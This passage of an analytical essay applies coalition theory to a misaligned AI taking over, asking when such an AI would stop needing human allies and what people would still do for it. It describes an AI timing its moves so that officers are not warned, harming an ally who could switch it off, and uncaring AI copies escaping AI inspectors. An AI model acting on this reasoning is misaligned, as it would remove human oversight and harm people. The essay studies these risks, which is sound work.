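Finally, nobody can make a binding promise. If they could, the AI and the officer with 5 could safely expel the other two. Humans might want such promises as well. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers offering compensation to misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over, in return for help in making later AIs safe. The basic obstacle is credible commitment, because each side needs a reason to believe the other will deliver.

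### When the opposition disappears

Like Riker's wartime allies, the AI's allies can become surplus when an enemy collapses, even if the AI's own power doesn't change. Suppose the AI, with a strength of 6, and the three officers, with a combined strength of 12, must all fight together to beat an enemy with a strength of 15. If the enemy's strength then falls to 5, the AI can win the war without the officers. It still can't drop them, because together they are stronger than it is and could also join the enemy.

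An AI with 13 units of power could expel all three human allies if they lost their power on leaving. If they kept it and joined the enemy, which has 5, the AI would face 17 and lose. If it kept only the officer with 3, it would have 16 against 14, so it would need just one human ally, and the weakest would be enough.

The AI's human allies are all surplus only if it can outweigh them and its remaining opponents combined, counting whatever power the allies take with them. It must also be able to keep itself running without human help. If it expects either condition to fail later, it has a reason to keep some allies now.

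### What people still do for AI

By the second test, no AI is close to managing without people, although people's part in AI research is shrinking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes people setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In a November update under the same title, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

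According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI conceded that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, which would explain part of the rise. A project also consists of many tasks. If five tasks in a row each succeeded 46 per cent of the time and nobody corrected the failures, the whole project would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

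Infobae also reports that the researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some first-stage researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

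Anthropic's figures are similar. In September, the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff used AI. But staff used it mainly as an assistant, not as a replacement (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the public version lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful because Anthropic removed it.

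Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. This figure probably overstates how much a misaligned AI would depend on people. Some of the waiting is for instructions the agents need, but some is for approvals that are needed only because the company requires them.

The same research at Anthropic suggests that junior staff become surplus first. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the share of junior people among the company's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The company tripled in size over a year, so it was not hiring fewer technical staff overall. As in McMullen's African cabinets, a group can need fewer of one kind of person without shrinking.

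### Chips, power stations and hands

AI depends on people even more for physical work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, construct buildings and maintain the power supply. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten.

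The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at below 10 per cent within 20 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks robots lack good software more than good hardware, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks robot hands are still much worse than human hands, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He also stresses the unwritten knowledge of chip factory workers. Cotra expects AI to learn much of this on the job, because companies have a strong incentive to automate such work.

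In a result from November, a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is useful work, but it doesn't settle whether an AI would still need human allies, because it is one task in a place that people built and maintain.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has made a careful count, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. The number matters for takeover because, once an AI needed only thousands of people, a few whom it had coerced or recruited could make a large difference. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low while AI still needs anyone, because a mine in Chile needs somebody on site, and thousands of other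 places have similar jobs where a robot can do 99 per cent of the work but not all of it.

An AI could need millions of human workers without needing them all as allies. Lee thinks an AI could run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. Those workers would have no say. Cotra also thinks an AI could keep firm control of the world while relying on people for essential physical tasks.

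Workers get a share of power only if they can jointly withhold something the AI needs. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if it refused to deal. If an AI needs 1,000 technicians and 100,000 people have the skill, it can replace any one of them. An organisation that could call all 100,000 out on strike, however, would have bargaining power. An ally who controls such an organisation is valuable for the same reason as an officer with a loyal regiment.

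### Rivals and uncertainty

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a vote buyer pays more people than it needs so that a rival can't cheaply break up its majority. An AI with an outside opponent has the same reason to keep partners it could spare. That reason disappears once the AI could beat everyone else combined, including any partners it drops.

A rival AI would restore the need for human allies. Suppose the AI of 13 is instead two AIs with different aims and powers of 6 and 7. Together they could expel all three officers, but the AI with 7 could then expel the one with 6. The weaker AI does better to join the officers with 3 and 4. Those three partners also have 13 out of 25, enough to expel the other AI and the officer with 5, who is the strongest human, and none of them then outweighs the other two combined. The weaker AI needs both of its human allies to reach that majority.

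This protection depends on the two AIs distrusting each other. If they could inspect each other's workings and make promises they couldn't break, their alliance would last and neither would need human allies.

Rival AIs might also compete for what people produce. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and vast differences in strength don't guarantee catastrophe. It considers four situations, from best to worst for people: they can punish the AI, it has rivals for their output, it has no rivals, or it has no long-term stake in them. Mohseni agrees that competition raises what people receive, but only up to what their help is worth. If an AI would lose 5 per cent of its output without people, no rival in the same position would offer them more than that.

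An AI may also keep an ally it doesn't need because it isn't sure it can win without him. Suppose the spoils are 100, and an officer who would make victory certain has to be given 5 to stay. If the AI thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing without him, it would lose 10 on average by dropping him, so it keeps him. If it thinks the chance is only 3 per cent, it would lose 3 on average, so it drops him.

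Riker's information effect, in which uncertainty leads to larger coalitions, therefore persists for a time, especially since an AI taking over a country would have no earlier case to learn from. It should weaken as the AI observes how its remaining opponents behave. Uncertainty about the ally himself is a reason to drop him, because an AI that suspects him of planning to switch it off is safer without him.

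### Paying with work

In Butterworth's argument, a surplus partner could pay to stay in the coalition because he would have been useful to an outsider. If an AI has no opponents, its human ally has no outsider to join, so he can offer only work that the AI can't get elsewhere.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people and could produce a fraction θ of its output without them will give up at most 1 − θ of all resources to keep their help. Suppose people need 5 per cent of resources to live as well as they did before AI, a small share because AI has made those resources more productive. An AI that can produce 90 per cent of its output without people could gain by leaving them that much, since its limit is 10 per cent, but one that can produce 97 per cent could not, since its limit is 3 per cent.

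The AI's general capability doesn't appear in this condition, because a more capable AI produces proportionately more with people and without them. But even if the AI still needs people, strong bargaining power may let it give them only enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before AI.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid work when AI is better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited and it would concentrate on what it does best. He allows an exception if energy can be turned into computing, since starving people to run more AI could then be profitable. If people add something, cooperation increases the total to be divided, so Riker's assumption of a fixed total no longer applies. Mohseni accepts that this gives an AI a reason to keep people, but only if their work adds more than the share they need.

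Ajeya Cotra describes a stage of automation, well past self-sufficiency, at which people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. By then an AI might not need human ideas either. An AI indifferent to people would then have no reason to keep them as allies, either for what they could pay to stay or for what they could add to the spoils. Even if its economy were so large that supporting people took only a tiny share, it would still lose something by supporting them.

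### Laws and the cost of breaking them

Laws can make an extra partner necessary, as veto rules do in American legislatures, and a law could require a human signature before an AI used force. The signer would have a place in the coalition as long as soldiers, officials or other machines would not act without the signature. If the AI controlled every machine that mattered, it could use force without the signature.

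Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) reach a similar conclusion about dictators. They argue that a ruler truly shares power only if the arrangement shifts power in a way that would make breaking the deal hurt him. Where institutions are weak, a partner with force of his own may still be able to protect himself. An official title would therefore protect an AI's ally less than control of a power station would, and that control would protect him less if the AI could seize the station.

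The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that law could protect people regardless of what AIs value, and that people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce such laws after people have lost their leverage. The enforcer would be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself, so people's safety would still depend on what AIs value. Legal thresholds therefore give an AI a reason to keep human partners only if something besides the law itself keeps those thresholds in force.

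Expelling a partner can also lead to losses. If people could still cause 10 units of damage after the AI broke with them, that would be a tenth of its output when it produces 100 units, but only a hundredth when it produces 1,000. In Mohseni's model, people whom the AI no longer needs can keep a 5 per cent share only if they can destroy more than 5 per cent of its output, so the damage they can threaten would have to grow as its output grows.

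The three officers' fear of being next doesn't restrain an AI with a power of 13, because nobody could expel it after it had removed everyone else. But an AI with a power of 11 that was about to grow might hesitate over the order of its moves, because openly moving against one officer could warn the others before it became too strong for them to stop.

In Sudduth's account, a ruler may leave harmless officers in place but give them almost nothing. An AI might do the same with an official whose salary was trivial to it. The official would keep his post but no longer have the power that made him a partner.

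### An AI that wants its allies to stay

In a parliament, a party may keep a surplus partner because the two want similar policies. An AI could likewise keep a human ally because it shares one of his goals or values him for his own sake. Such motives are the only reason that could still hold if the AI had all the power and needed no one, and they depend entirely on the AI's aims.

A misaligned AI might care about people to some degree and still have other aims its developers didn't intend. Mohseni gives the AI's care for people a weight α between 0 and 1 and its own goal the rest. To keep a fully independent AI willing to leave people the share x that makes them as well off as before, the weight has to be at least

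α = κx/(κx + b)

where κ is what the AI produces towards its own goal per unit of resources and b is people's welfare before AI. In Mohseni's units b is about 0.63. If x is 5 per cent and κ is 10, the required weight is 0.44. If κ is 1,000, it is 0.99. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the direction does not. The more an AI can do with a resource, the more it has to care about people to leave it to them.

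The result changes if people's needs shrink as the AI improves. With κ at 1,000 and people needing only 0.05 per cent of resources, the required weight is 0.44 again. An AI whose goal can be satisfied also loses little by being generous. Mohseni's claim that nearly perfect alignment becomes necessary therefore assumes that the AI can always use more resources, and that its use grows without limit relative to what people need.

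AIs can also stop caring about people as they are copied and modified. Suppose versions that care about people leave them 5 per cent of resources, other versions keep everything, and versions with more resources spread faster. Inspectors can prevent the uncaring versions from taking over if the expected penalty exceeds 5 per cent. If they catch a fifth of these versions and confiscate half of what each has, the expected penalty is 10 per cent. But if the inspectors are AIs from the same population, the expected penalty falls as uncaring versions spread among them. In this example it becomes too small once half of the population has stopped caring.

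The ambitious people in Davidson's argument would be poor candidates for this kind of protection. They join because they want power for themselves, and an AI with decisive weight has to give up some of its own power to satisfy them. It would give up much less to keep someone who shared its goal and wanted no power, or someone who asked only to be left alone. The people easiest to recruit with an offer of power may therefore be the ones the AI has most reason to drop.

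### Losing a share and coming to harm

Riker's principle predicts that winners will stop sharing with a partner they don't need, but not what they will do to him next. A party that loses its ministries goes into opposition, while a dictator may imprison an officer he purges, because the officer could come back with troops. An ally who knew how to switch an AI off would pose a similar threat, so the AI might have reason to harm him even if he asked for no share.

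*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI takeover could be a catastrophe because humanity could lose control of its future, people could lose their rights and the chance to live good lives, or everyone could die. The size principle applies mainly to the loss of control. The other outcomes depend on what the AI wants and on what people still have that it could use.

Matthew Barnett, who has written in favour of giving AIs legal freedoms, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People would then keep what they had before AI but lose their influence over the AI. But an AI could also make people poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

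A useful partner can decline in number without any hostility toward it. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But people could decide how many to breed, and an AI would not automatically have that control over humans.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems eventually kill their human allies. The AIs declare themselves the new government, and less than half of humanity sides with them and helps them win a war against the rest. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AIs begin using living things, including humans, as material and fuel. The allies become surplus and lose their power when the war ends, but a long period of comfort follows before the AIs kill them. The story is a scenario, not evidence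 that events would go this way.

Cotra points out that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself. Until then, its dependence on people would protect humanity as a whole much better than it would protect particular allies. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to keep them alive, but it could remove the officials who had helped it win if someone else could keep the workers at their jobs.
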